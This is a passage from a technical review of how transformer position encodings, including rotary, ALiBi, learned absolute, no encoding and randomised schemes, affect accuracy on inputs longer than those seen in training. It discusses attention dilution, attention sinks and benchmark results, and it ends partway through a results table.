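Suppose K = 2 and the test sequence has 48 tokens. The last token is at position 48 and the target is at position 46, and both rows are untrained. The head has learned nothing that would make it attend more to position 46 than to position 45 or 30. It may still attend strongly to one of the first 16 positions, but that position stays the same when the sequence gets longer.

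The measurements are consistent with this argument. Accuracy on longer sequences was between 8% and 10% whether weight decay was absent, weak or strong. With strong decay, the head's preferred position averaged 12.7 (counting from 0), close to 13, the target's position in a 16-token training sequence. Without decay, the preferred position was lower and varied more between runs.

Singh and colleagues also tried to repair the trained table by stretching it to cover longer sequences, reusing its last row or rescaling the position numbers. Accuracy stayed at 5% to 6%. Rescaling 48 positions to fit 16 rows, for example, puts tokens two places apart only two thirds of a row apart, which loses the distance the task depends on.

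A larger model with learned absolute vectors failed in the same way. It had two layers, four heads per layer and feed-forward networks, and it had to output the token three places back at every position in the sequence. The rotary version scored 100% at 48 tokens. The absolute version scored 66% at 24 tokens, 51% at 32 and 37% at 48. These scores are close to the share of positions covered in training (67%, 50% and 33%), because the model was accurate at the first 16 positions and performed at about chance level on the rest.

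The cause here is missing training and not a positional shortcut, since the absolute model counted back correctly wherever it had trained vectors.

### Attention dilution with numbers

The rotary model with K = 1 also lost accuracy, even though its preferred distance never changed. Singh and colleagues explain this by attention dilution. The softmax gives the target the weight

a = e^(s*) / Σ e^(s)

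where s* is the target's score and the sum covers all L tokens. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s*) gives

a = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r)

where r is the average of e^(s − s*) over the other L − 1 tokens. A small r means that the competitors score well below the target. Each extra token adds a positive amount to the denominator, so the target's weight always falls.

For K = 3, the researchers measured the weight at different lengths and fitted a value of 0.0096 for r. This is equivalent to every competitor scoring about 4.6 points below the target. The formula then gives:

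| Sequence length | (L − 1)r | Weight on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 48 | 0.45 | 69% |
| 105 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.59 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 95.99 | 1% |

The last three rows go beyond the lengths tested and assume that r stays the same. The fit explained 91% to 94% of the variation for the three values of K.

Accuracy can stay high even as the weight on the target falls. With K = 2, the target's weight at 48 tokens was 69%, but the model was always right because the remaining 31% was spread over 47 random tokens and no wrong answer came close. With K = 1, the fitted r was about three times as large as with K = 2, and the head lost accuracy. Singh and colleagues treat K = 1 as a special case because the target is next to the last token, whose score the head must suppress.

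The encoding affects how fast dilution happens. A T5 bias is the same for all distant tokens, so each additional one competes as strongly as the last. The number of channels in each rotary head also affects dilution. Dividing the same width among four heads gave each head fewer channels and a broader peak, and the average weight at 48 tokens fell from 69% to 30%.

Dilution doesn't depend on rotary encoding. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that it must occur whenever scores stay within fixed limits. If the scores of n tokens all lie between m and M, the softmax numerator is at most e^M and the denominator is at least n · e^m. No token can then receive more than e^(M − m)/n of the attention weight, which approaches zero as n grows. The paper extends the result to transformers with a finite vocabulary, for heads that attend to the whole input.

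One remedy is to increase the scores with the length of the input. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes multiplying every score by s · log N, where N is the number of tokens and s is an adjustable constant. If each competing token originally scores g points below the target, its weight relative to the target becomes N^(−sg). The combined relative weight of about N such tokens is then N^(1 − sg), which shrinks as the input gets longer if sg is greater than 1. With sg = 1.5, the target receives about 91% of the weight among 100 tokens and 99% among 10,000. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues against using the same factor for every head, because heads differ in how much scaling they need.

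### What a task with random tokens can show

The fixed-offset task involves only one operation, so we can check each step of an explanation. In this task, a rotary head can learn a distance and use it in longer sequences, and a table of learned position vectors fails at positions whose rows are untrained. Real text differs from this task in ways that affect both conclusions.

In this task, the target is always at a distance covered in training, and longer sequences only add competitors at new distances. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested the opposite case, moving the target to new distances while keeping the context length at 256. An eight-layer decoder had to remember the ten tokens before one control token and reproduce them after a second. The delay between the two control tokens ranged from 15 to 25 tokens in training and went outside that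 range in testing.

All the models were accurate at the trained delays. At new delays, rotary encoding did worst and no encoding did best, with ALiBi in between. The position numbers had been seen in training, so untrained positions can't explain the failures. Nevermann and Gros suggest that the models may have had difficulty computing the distance to the previous control token, but they don't establish the mechanism. Training on a wider range of delays improved accuracy at new ones, although the benefit grew more slowly than the range. The proof of transfer under rotary encoding covers only a fixed distance, so it doesn't guarantee transfer in tasks where the relevant distance changes.

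The fixed-offset task also cannot show whether a model would choose a positional rule over one based on content. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied that choice in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. In their sequences, a trigger token appears twice, and the model must predict that the second trigger will be followed by the same token as the first. The content rule is to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, which is what an induction head does. In training, however, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equalled the number between the answer and the second trigger, so a model could also succeed by copying the middle token of the sequence.

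Kawata and colleagues prove that the variety of the training data determines which rule a simplified one-layer transformer learns. If ℓ is the number of irrelevant tokens in each stretch and q(ℓ) its probability, their measure is

R = max(q(ℓ)/ℓ) / Σ(q(ℓ)/ℓ)

When every sequence has ℓ = 10, R equals 1. R falls to about 0.14 when ℓ is drawn uniformly from 10 to 19, and to about 0.04 when the range is 10 to 109. The model learns the content rule when R is below one threshold, and the positional shortcut when R is above a second, somewhat higher threshold. The shortcut fails when the two stretches differ in length. Both thresholds fall in proportion as the number of possible trigger tokens rises, because each trigger appears less often and the content rule is harder to learn.

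The model in this proof has absolute position vectors, and its input already includes the identity of the previous token. It takes a single large training step on each of two matrices, which is very different from how language models train. Still, the proof shows that a shortcut can arise from uniform data even when a content rule would fit equally well, whereas the fixed-offset task has no content rule.

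Results from small models may not carry over to language models. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256, using nine position encodings and three model sizes. No encoding worked on every task. Models with sinusoidal vectors succeeded at returning the item at a given place in a list, models with relative encodings succeeded at the induction task, and only models without an encoding succeeded at matching brackets nested to any depth. The sinusoidal result is a counterexample to the idea that models with absolute encodings can only memorise positions.

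Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. These models failed to return items from long lists, which small transformers trained for the task had learned to do, but they could check whether a connection appeared in a list describing a network, which the small transformers had failed to learn. The researchers conclude that what a language model can do depends on its data and training as well as its architecture.

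### Training with randomised position numbers

If a model fails because some position vectors are untrained, training can include those vectors without using longer sequences. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) did this by drawing position numbers at random from a range much larger than the sequence. For a sequence of n tokens, they drew n different numbers between 1 and 2,048 and sorted them, so five tokens might receive 14, 230, 231, 977 and 1,850. The numbers still give the order of the tokens, but not how many tokens lie between them. The method draws a new set for every training batch and also uses random numbers at test time.

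The experiments used small encoders with about 250,000 parameters and 15 tasks, such as reversing a string and adding binary numbers. Training sequences had up to 40 tokens and test sequences 41 to 500. On each task, Ruoss and colleagues reported the best of 30 runs for every encoding. The best randomised encoding beat the best ordinary one by an average of 12.0 percentage points, and by up to 43.5 points on a single task. These are some of the results, with ordinary accuracy first and randomised accuracy second:

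| Task | Learned absolute | Rotary | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 50.7% → 52.9% | 51.9% → 69.9% | 58.3% → 95.1% |
| Duplicate a string | 50.8% → 53.0% | 50.9% → 68.9% | 51.7% → 75.1% |
| Find a missing duplicate | 51.0% → 52.7% | 56.5% → 88.7% | 54.0% → 100.0% |
| Add binary numbers | 49.8% → 61.7% | 50.4% → 60.2% | 54.3% → 64.5% |
| Sort | 25.9% → 99.5% | 30.6% → 99.6% | 91.9% → 100.0% |

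Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the other four tasks. The relative encoding comes from Transformer-XL, a 2019 language model.

Randomised training trained every row of the learned position table. This was enough for sorting but made almost no difference to reversing or duplicating strings, so untrained rows were only one of the obstacles. Ordinary rotary models have no such table, but they also do poorly on longer reasoning tasks. Randomised training improved them on all five tasks, which suggests that unfamiliar distances had contributed to their failures.

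Leaving the numbers unsorted in the sinusoidal model lowered its average accuracy by 15.7 points, and the model did no better than guessing on almost every task.

Singh and colleagues cite the method as a remedy for untrained vectors but did not try it on the fixed-offset task. It might not suit that task because, unlike the random offsets used by Kiyono and colleagues, randomised numbers also change the distances between tokens. In a 40-token sequence, neighbouring tokens are about 50 numbers apart on average, and the gap varies widely. A single head could no longer find the second token back by attending at a fixed distance, and would need some other way to count the tokens in between.

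The method also requires developers to choose a range that covers the longest input they expect. Ruoss and colleagues tested it only on synthetic tasks, and they note that attention still becomes less concentrated as inputs get longer.

### Fractional positions and larger models

*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) removes the need to choose a maximum length by allowing fractional positions. In training, the method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each token, sorts the numbers and multiplies them by 1,000. At test time, it spaces the positions evenly over the same range. If the longest training input has 20 tokens, a 20-token test input has gaps of 50 between positions and a 40-token input has gaps of 25. The positions in a longer input are therefore closer together but still within the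 trained range.

On a text-copying task, a model with sinusoidal vectors and fractional positions was about 80% accurate on inputs twice as long as those in training. A model without position encoding was only about 20% accurate at one and a half times the training length. Randomised whole-number positions often gave poor results even at training lengths, which the researchers attribute to slower learning.

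Accuracy depended heavily on how closely the test positions matched the training positions. A rotary model with fractional positions averaged 83.7% accuracy on longer copying inputs. Drawing the training positions from a bell-shaped distribution but keeping the even spacing at test time reduced accuracy to zero. Spacing the test positions to follow the same bell shape raised it to 81.9%.

The evidence from ordinary language is much weaker. Shimizu and colleagues trained models about the size of the smaller GPT-2 and tested them on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. On inputs longer than the training window, fractional positions raised average accuracy from 34.5% to 35.8%. Part of the gain came from WinoGrande, where accuracy rose from 46% to 50%, the score expected from guessing on its two-choice questions.

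A test on larger models gave clearer results. Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, combined randomised positions with YaRN, a method that rescales rotary angles so that a model can process longer inputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a rotary model with seven billion parameters, on questions that required combining three facts from a text of up to 8,000 tokens. They then tested it on texts of up to 128,000 tokens:

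| Fine-tuning method | Average up to 8,000 tokens | At 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 95.1% | 63.0% |
| YaRN | 90.5% | 67.2% |
| Randomised positions, with YaRN only at test time | 82.9% | 72.8% |
| Randomised positions with YaRN throughout | 91.4% | 83.9% |

Randomised positions helped most at the greatest length, but without YaRN in training they lowered scores by 12 points at lengths the model had been trained on. Both randomised methods gradually widened the range of position numbers during training. On a second benchmark, which tests whether a model can find earlier passages in a long conversation, using the full range from the start lowered the combined method's average on longer inputs from 72.7% to 66.5%.

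## Ten reasoning tasks at up to twice the training length

In the fixed-offset task, the target is always at a distance seen in training. Most reasoning tasks combine several operations, and the distances often grow with the input. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared encodings on ten such tasks and got a very different ranking. Decoders with no position encoding did best, and rotary encoding did little better than sinusoidal vectors.

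### Five encodings compared

The researchers trained decoders with about 107 million parameters from scratch, using three random seeds for every combination of task and encoding. The five options were no encoding, T5 bias, ALiBi, rotary encoding and sinusoidal vectors. They used sinusoidal vectors as the absolute encoding because a learned table has no vectors for unseen positions. The tasks were:

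- copying a list of words, and reversing one
- adding two numbers, summing digits modulo 10, evaluating a polynomial, and sorting
- deciding whether a list of bits contains an even number of ones (parity), and following a chain of assignments such as a = −1, b = −a
- two existing datasets: SCAN, which turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and PCFG, which applies nested editing operations to strings

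SCAN and PCFG are already divided into shorter examples for training and longer ones for testing. For the other eight tasks, lengths generally ran from 1 to 20 in training and from 1 to 40 in testing. Length means the number of items in a problem, such as words or digits. An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

Most models were perfect or nearly perfect at the trained lengths. On longer problems, the models without an encoding matched or beat those with T5 bias, which was the best explicit encoding. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and rotary encoding and sinusoidal vectors did poorly. The overall result is an average rank across tasks, which gives the order of the encodings but not the size of the gaps. An encoding can rank first on a task and still fail on most of the longer problems.

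Kazemnejad and colleagues later trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, mostly source code, with a training window of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity on the last tokens of each file while varying how much earlier text the model received. These are the results for files of 2,500 to 2,750 tokens:

| Context in tokens | No encoding | ALiBi | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
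| 1,024 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1,200 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,400 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 120 |
| 1,600 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 503 |
| 1,800 | 25.7 | 12.4 | 622 |
| 2,048 | 115 | 37.7 | 676 |

The rotary model failed on inputs slightly longer than its training window. The other two worked on longer inputs. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe them as generalising up to 1,800 tokens, although both had already deteriorated sharply at that length in every group of files.

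Low perplexity on a long input can also mean that a model is ignoring most of it. The researchers cite work that reproduced ALiBi's results by masking every token beyond a fixed distance. In preliminary tests, they fine-tuned the three large models on the reasoning tasks, and the encodings performed identically. The examples were much shorter than 1,024 tokens, so pretraining had already covered their positions.

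### How a decoder without an encoding finds positions

Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that models without a positional encoding can, in principle, keep track of order by computing positions from the causal mask and distances from those positions. Their construction needs only three coordinates of each token's vector, which leaves the others free for content.

As long as later layers leave the stored position intact, any head in them can compute the score

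s(t, i) = content score − (t − i)

which is the same as an ALiBi score with a slope of 1. The feed-forward network could also store some other function of the position, which would allow more complex patterns.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers compared their attention patterns on SCAN. They calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each head in one model and each head in another, and kept the smallest value in each layer. The divergence is zero when two sets of attention weights are identical. By this measure, models without an encoding were closest to models with T5 bias and furthest from rotary and sinusoidal models. This suggests that the models without an encoding had learned to use distance. The evidence is indirect, because one pair of similar heads is enough to make two layers look alike, and similar attention weights can come from different calculations.

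### Writing out intermediate steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether the encoding still matters when a model writes its working in a scratchpad before answering. On an addition problem, for example, the model might write the two current digits, their sum, the carry and the digits still to add. They created different scratchpad formats by including or omitting each of five such components. They limited the training problems to length 8 because scratchpads make sequences very long.

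Scratchpads helped only with addition, whatever the encoding or format. With the full scratchpad format, the best addition models were again those with T5 bias or no positional encoding. Their heads attended both to nearby tokens, such as the current step, and to distant ones, such as the original problem. ALiBi models attended mostly to nearby tokens, while rotary and sinusoidal models spread their attention more evenly over all distances.

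### Why rotary encoding passes one test and fails another

These results seem to conflict with those of Singh and colleagues, whose two-layer rotary model was always right at three times its training length. The studies differ mainly in the distances their tasks require.

Singh and colleagues' model always had to look back the same number of tokens, but in copying, the distance depends on the length of the list. Suppose each word is one token and the copy directly follows a list of n words. When the model predicts each word of the copy, the original word is n − 1 tokens before the latest token. This distance is at most 19 in training but 39 for a list of 40 words. In reversing, the distance starts at 0 and rises by two with each word, reaching 38 in training and 78 in testing.

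A rotary head that had learned to look 19 places back would do the same with a 40-word list and find the wrong word. The proof that rotary rules transfer would still hold, but this rule would no longer fit the task. To copy lists of any length, a model has to work out the list's length, n, or use content, for example by finding the last copied word in the original list and taking the next one. Training included some pairs of tokens 39 places apart, but the earlier token was never the one to copy.

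*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation with an experiment on addition. Both numbers were padded on the left to the same width, which keeps matching digits a fixed distance apart however long the numbers are. With a width of 20, for example, that distance is always 21 places. Encoders were trained on numbers of up to five digits. With absolute encoding, accuracy dropped drastically at six digits. With a relative encoding that learns a vector for each distance, accuracy declined gradually on much longer numbers, then fell abruptly at 50 digits. At that length the numbers filled the whole width, leaving none of the padding that had always separated them in training.

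Kazemnejad and colleagues didn't pad their numbers. In "5 3 7 2 6 + 1 9 1 7", the final digits are five places apart, but that distance depends on the length of the second number. The two experiments also used different types of transformer, and neither Sabbaghi and colleagues' relative encoding nor their format exactly matches the rotary test. Still, Sabbaghi and colleagues' result shows that the layout of a problem can determine whether a rule based on distance works on longer problems.

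The two comparisons of rotary encoding also used different absolute encodings. Singh and colleagues used learned vectors, which were untrained beyond position 16, while the other comparison used sinusoidal vectors, which are defined at every position. Rotary encoding can therefore be far better than learned vectors and only slightly better than sinusoidal ones.

Singh and colleagues also scored each token separately, whereas in the ten-task comparison an answer counted as correct only if every token was right. If a model gets 98% of tokens right and its errors are independent, only about 45% of its 40-token answers will be fully correct.

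Attention dilution makes long problems harder under every encoding, but it is unlikely to explain the ranking. Nevermann and Gros got a similar ranking from new target distances alone, without adding tokens.

### Simulating automata

A model can also fail on longer inputs because of an intermediate value that training rarely produced. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, found evidence of this in transformers that simulate finite automata. An automaton has a fixed set of states, and each input symbol σ moves it from one state to the next:

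qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Parity needs two states, even and odd, and each 1 in the input switches between them. A recurrent network can update the state in order, one step per symbol, but a transformer usually has far fewer layers than the sequence has symbols. Liu and colleagues call any solution that needs far fewer layers than steps a shortcut. This differs from a positional shortcut because it can be exactly correct and needn't depend on position. For parity, attention can count the 1s in parallel, and a feed-forward network can then compute whether the count is even.

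The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on every automaton. But training was unreliable. On parity, the best two-layer model scored 99.8%, while the median was 83.0%. Altabaa and colleagues found that their small transformers could not even fit the parity training data.

In one automaton task, the model had to mark each point at which the string so far consisted of complete repeats of "abab". When every input was "abababab" and so on, the answer was yes at every fourth position, so a model could score perfectly from position alone. In another version, half the inputs were random strings, so the letters mattered. Models with sinusoidal vectors reached 100% on both versions. Models with a linear encoding, whose vectors grow in proportion to position, had difficulty learning the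 task, probably because the encoding lacks the repeating pattern of sines and cosines.

Liu and colleagues then trained models on inputs of 40 symbols and tested them on longer ones, using parity and a task with nested brackets. Accuracy dropped sharply. Randomly shifting the position numbers in training covered every position in the test. This improved accuracy but did not make it perfect, so untrained positions were only part of the problem. Removing the position encoding had a similar effect.

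For parity, the likely remaining cause of errors is an unfamiliar number of ones. With equal chances of 0 and 1, a 40-symbol sequence contains about 20 ones on average, and 36 or more occur about once in 11 million sequences. When the researchers kept the length at 40 but changed the proportion of ones, accuracy fell as the counts became less familiar. An 80-symbol sequence contains about 40 ones on average, so longer inputs bring unfamiliar counts even if every position is familiar.

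Shifting examples can also introduce misleading patterns. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to train their absolute encoders on later positions by adding zeros to the right of both numbers, so 12 + 34 might become 1200 + 3400. The models were more than 99.9% accurate on shifted examples but still failed on longer numbers. In training, any non-zero digit beyond the fifth place came with a zero in the units place. On 10-digit sums, most errors were in the units digit.

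An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, remained perfectly accurate on the longer automaton inputs. Transformers also did when they wrote out intermediate states and had a bias towards recent tokens, a combination that led them to compute each state from the previous one. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that writing out steps in a scratchpad didn't help on parity, so the benefit seems to depend on how a model uses those steps.

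### Later tests of decoders without an encoding

Later experiments partly confirm the 2023 ranking but show that the advantage of using no encoding can be limited. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer decoders on inputs of up to 50 tokens to copy strings and to perform induction, which means finding an earlier symbol and returning the one after it.

They also used the flip-flop task, a sequence of write, ignore and read instructions, each followed by a bit. At a read instruction, the model must return the bit from the most recent write instruction. The test sequences were 512 tokens long and contained either very few write instructions (sparse) or many (dense). The table gives the percentage of sequences that were completely correct, averaged over four runs:

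| Test | No encoding | Learned absolute | Relative | Rotary | Randomised positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, 50–100 tokens | 12.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 27.0 |
| Induction, 50–100 tokens | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 45.4 |
| Flip-flop, sparse | 99.97 | 90.6 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 86.9 |
| Flip-flop, dense | 0.15 | 27.4 | 41.2 | 100 | 12.6 |

Models without positional encoding again beat those with rotary encoding on copying and induction, but both solved few of the longer problems. All five methods scored zero on inputs of more than 100 tokens. On the dense flip-flop test, models with rotary encoding were always right and those without positional encoding were almost always wrong. Some averages come from runs that differed widely, especially for randomised positions on induction and relative encoding on dense flip-flops.

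Opper and colleagues suggest that the position signal from the causal mask becomes too weak in longer inputs. They also suggest that several write instructions close together interfere with it. Their experiments don't test these explanations separately.

On ordinary text, Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, compared models with 125 million parameters and a training window of 2,048 tokens. The results below are perplexities on web text, converted from the logarithms that they report. The last row is their own method, FIRE:

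| Encoding | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| Rotary | 21.5 | 29.2 | 33.8 |
| ALiBi | 24.9 | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| T5 bias | 21.4 | 22.1 | 24.1 |
| FIRE | 21.2 | 21.0 | 21.2 |

The model without a positional encoding did worse than the rotary model at the training length but better on longer text. The model with T5 bias did better than both at every length, and T5 bias also ranked high among the explicit encodings on the reasoning tasks.

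FIRE learns a function that converts distance into an adjustment to the attention score. In its simplest form, it divides the distance by the position of the current token:

b(i, j) = f((i − j) / i)

A token 1,000 places back from position 2,000 gives f an input of 0.5, as does a token 4,000 places back from position 8,000. The input stays between 0 and 1 at any length, so longer text does not take it outside the trained range. The full version also represents short distances in finer detail and uses a fixed divisor for short inputs. Li and colleagues' results show that an explicit encoding can generalise better than no encoding when its inputs stay within the range seen in training.

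Training on related tasks can also change the ranking. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) tested whether learning one task helps a model solve longer examples of another, and rotary encoding consistently beat no encoding. Nevermann and Gros got a different result when they trained models on two copying tasks with different ranges of delay, one requiring all the source tokens and the other only the even numbers. For rotary models, adding a second task with a neighbouring range of delays mostly reduced accuracy at new distances. Models with ALiBi or no encoding mostly improved at moderately new distances but got worse at larger ones.

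When the ranges were far apart, the models with ALiBi or no encoding lost accuracy on full copying even at delays they had trained on, but rotary models did not. The effect of a second task therefore depends on the tasks and distances as well as the encoding.

### Filtering tokens before measuring distance

Opper and colleagues attribute failures on longer inputs to two problems acting together. Ordinary attention never completely removes irrelevant tokens, and the position encoding may accidentally raise their scores at distances not seen in training. Their method, threshold relative attention, changes both parts of the calculation.

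A head first computes the usual content scores and removes every token whose score is zero or less. It then counts backwards through the remaining tokens, so the nearest has distance 1, the next has distance 2 and so on. The final score is

s = content score + δ^D

where D is the new distance and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. If δ is 0.5, the nearest remaining token receives an extra 0.5 and the next receives 0.25. In the flip-flop task, a head that keeps only write instructions would give the latest one a distance of 1, whether 10 or 500 ignored tokens came after it. Removing irrelevant tokens also means that they no longer contribute to attention dilution.

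The method scored 100% on all four tests in the flip-flop and copying table. On inputs of 200 to 300 tokens, it still scored 98.2% on copying and 99.3% on induction. In another test, models had to give the symbol just before or just after either the first or the last occurrence of a trigger. Rotary models trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens were about 99% accurate on inputs of 51 to 500 tokens for the first occurrence, but only 34% to 38% accurate for the last. Threshold relative attention scored between 96% and 100% on all four versions.

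Two other designs address only part of the problem that Opper and colleagues describe. The Forgetting Transformer has a similar preference for recent tokens but measures ordinary distance and keeps every token. On copying, it scored 97.7% at 50 to 100 tokens and 3.5% at 200 to 300 tokens. On induction, it scored 15% at 50 to 100 tokens. The Differential Transformer uses extra attention heads to reduce the weight on irrelevant tokens but keeps rotary encoding, and it scored under 5% on both tasks at 50 to 100 tokens. These results suggest that both changes are useful, but the designs differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of each change.

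The language results are weaker evidence that filtering is needed. Opper and colleagues trained models of about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text with a window of 128 tokens. At that length, threshold relative attention had a perplexity of 30.0, compared with 30.1 for rotary encoding and 31.7 for no encoding. On inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, most encodings deteriorated quickly, while threshold relative attention improved slightly. The Forgetting Transformer also improved without removing tokens, although its perplexity was consistently a little higher.

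## Rotary models on inputs longer than their training window

Rotary models did poorly on the ten reasoning tasks when problems were longer than in training, and large language models can fail in the same way on long documents. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has a training window of 8,192 tokens. In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks such as finding a number hidden in a long text. The model scored 91.5% at 8,192 tokens and 0.03% at twice that length.

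When an input is twice as long as the training window, almost every answer is wrong, even though about three quarters of the token pairs are at distances that occurred in training. This is surprising because the model's attention scores depend on position only through distance.

### Angles that did not occur in training

The failure begins in the slow channels. Consider a head with 128 coordinates, a base of 10,000 and a training window of 4,096 tokens, as in Llama 2. It has 64 channels, numbered from 0. Channel 56 turns by

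θ₅₆ = 10,000^(−112/128) ≈ 0.000316 radians per token

Suppose that a query and a key match perfectly in this channel, so that they point in the same direction before rotation. The channel then contributes the cosine of the rotation angle to the score, multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors (here 1):

| Distance in tokens | Angle | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 37° | 0.80 |
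| 4,096 | 74° | 0.27 |
| 6,144 | 111° | −0.36 |
| 8,192 | 148° | −0.85 |

This match always raised the score in training, but beyond about 4,970 tokens it lowers the score, and the model has had no chance to learn to correct for this.

A fast channel doesn't have this problem. Channel 8 rotates by about 18 degrees per token and completes 206 turns within the training window, so a longer input produces no new angles.

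In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) suggest that slow channels also give a model access to absolute position. Such a channel never completes a turn in training, so every token is at a unique angle from the first token. The network could use that angle to identify the token's position. They infer this from the geometry rather than measuring it in a model. If they are right, a rotary model could depend on absolute position even though its scores depend only on distance.

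### Fast channels for place, slow channels for content

The damage from unfamiliar angles depends on how much a model relies on its slow channels. Barbero and colleagues studied this in Gemma 7B, an open Google model with 128 channels per head. A channel's contribution to a score cannot exceed the length of the query in that channel multiplied by the length of the key there, so they used these lengths to measure how heavily the model could be using each channel.

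On ten quotations from Shakespeare, the slow channels had much greater lengths on average in every layer. The value vectors, which the model does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation probably caused it. Length gives only an upper limit on a channel's contribution, because two long vectors at right angles contribute nothing. Results in Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these.

Fast channels were most active in the first and last layers. In the first layer, one head attended to the current token and another to the previous token, regardless of what those tokens were. Heads that select tokens by position are called positional heads.

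Barbero and colleagues prove that a rotary head can make such a pattern as sharp as required for inputs up to any fixed length. In their construction, all the keys are identical and the query is the same vector rotated by one step, so the query and key line up exactly when they are one token apart. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of alignment in their fixed-offset models. A head without position encoding cannot produce the pattern, because it gives two copies of a word the same score wherever they appear.

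Content heads select tokens by what they are, and slow channels suit them because these channels respond little to distance. Some heads combine slow and fast channels. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as at the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise attends to the first token of the input. Its fast channels detect an apostrophe one place back, and the researchers believe that a band of slow channels directs attention to the first token otherwise.

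The fixed-offset task therefore needs only fast channels, which longer inputs don't affect. Finding a fact in a long document needs content heads, and on longer inputs their slow channels rotate to angles they didn't reach in training.

Barbero and colleagues also tried leaving the slowest channels unrotated, a method they call p-RoPE. They trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with a window of about 8,000 tokens. Leaving the slowest quarter of channels unrotated gave a perplexity of 4.44 on the Wiki dataset, compared with 4.46 for ordinary rotary encoding and 4.86 for no encoding. Removing the slow rotations therefore did not worsen perplexity. The test inputs fitted within the training window, so the experiment does not show whether p-RoPE helps on longer inputs.

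### How long inputs disable the attention sink

Unfamiliar angles change some attention scores, but this alone does not explain why accuracy falls almost to zero. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to the attention sink, the token that absorbs unneeded attention. Rotary models have no position vectors, so their sink works differently from GPT-2's.

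The researchers examined the queries and keys of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. In a typical head, the keys formed a tight cluster away from the origin. The queries formed another cluster in a broadly opposite direction, so the average score between a query and a key was negative. The first token's key was unusually short, which put its score close to zero for any query. This was higher than the average score, so the head attended to the first token by default. Another token could attract attention only if its score rose to about zero or above.

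Rotation disturbs this arrangement because it turns each token by a different amount, spreading both clusters around the origin. The models had adapted to this within the training window, where rotation made the average query and key point further apart. On longer inputs, the clusters spread until they overlapped. Some irrelevant keys then pointed in the same direction as the query and scored higher than the sink, so the head began mixing their content into its output.

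A hypothetical example separates the effect of rotation from attention dilution. Suppose the sink scores 0 and each of 8,000 other tokens scores −10. The sink then receives 73% of the attention weight. Doubling the number of other tokens reduces its share to 58% through dilution alone. If rotation also raises the scores of those 16,000 tokens to −6, the sink's share drops to 2.5%.

The measurements in Llama 3 fit this account:

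- The sink's share of attention varied but remained stable up to the training length of 8,192 tokens. It then fell sharply and approached zero on longer inputs.
- Without the rotation, the sink's share stayed roughly constant at every length.
- The highest score between a query and any key rose steadily with length when the researchers applied the rotation, but not when they left it out.

The comparison without rotation involves the same number of tokens, so dilution cannot be the main reason for the sink's decline. In all three models, the average similarity between queries and keys started to rise only after the training length, which was 2,048 tokens for OLMo and 8,192 for the other two.

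Wertheimer and colleagues also prove that, as the input grows, rotation must eventually spread out an idealised cluster whose points all lie along one direction. The cluster's stable rank, which measures how evenly the points spread over the available directions, at least doubles.

These results show that the sink fails at about the same length as the model. A more direct test of the explanation would be to restore the sink's weight on long inputs and check whether accuracy recovers.

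### Training with rotations that stay in range

Wertheimer and colleagues derive two requirements from their account. The clusters must stay separated however long the input becomes, and their smallest separation must occur within the training window. If the second requirement isn't met, longer inputs will bring the clusters closer together than the model has learned to handle.

The RoPE-ID method rotates only half the channels in each head. The unrotated half keeps the clusters apart. The rotated half turns at speeds ranging from two turns per training window to one turn every 32 tokens, so training covers every angle. To counter attention dilution, the method can also increase all scores as the input gets longer.

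The researchers trained models with one billion and three billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, using a window of 4,096 tokens. They then tested the models on RULER without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the training length, twice that length and four times that length:

| Encoding | 1B: 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 3B: 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
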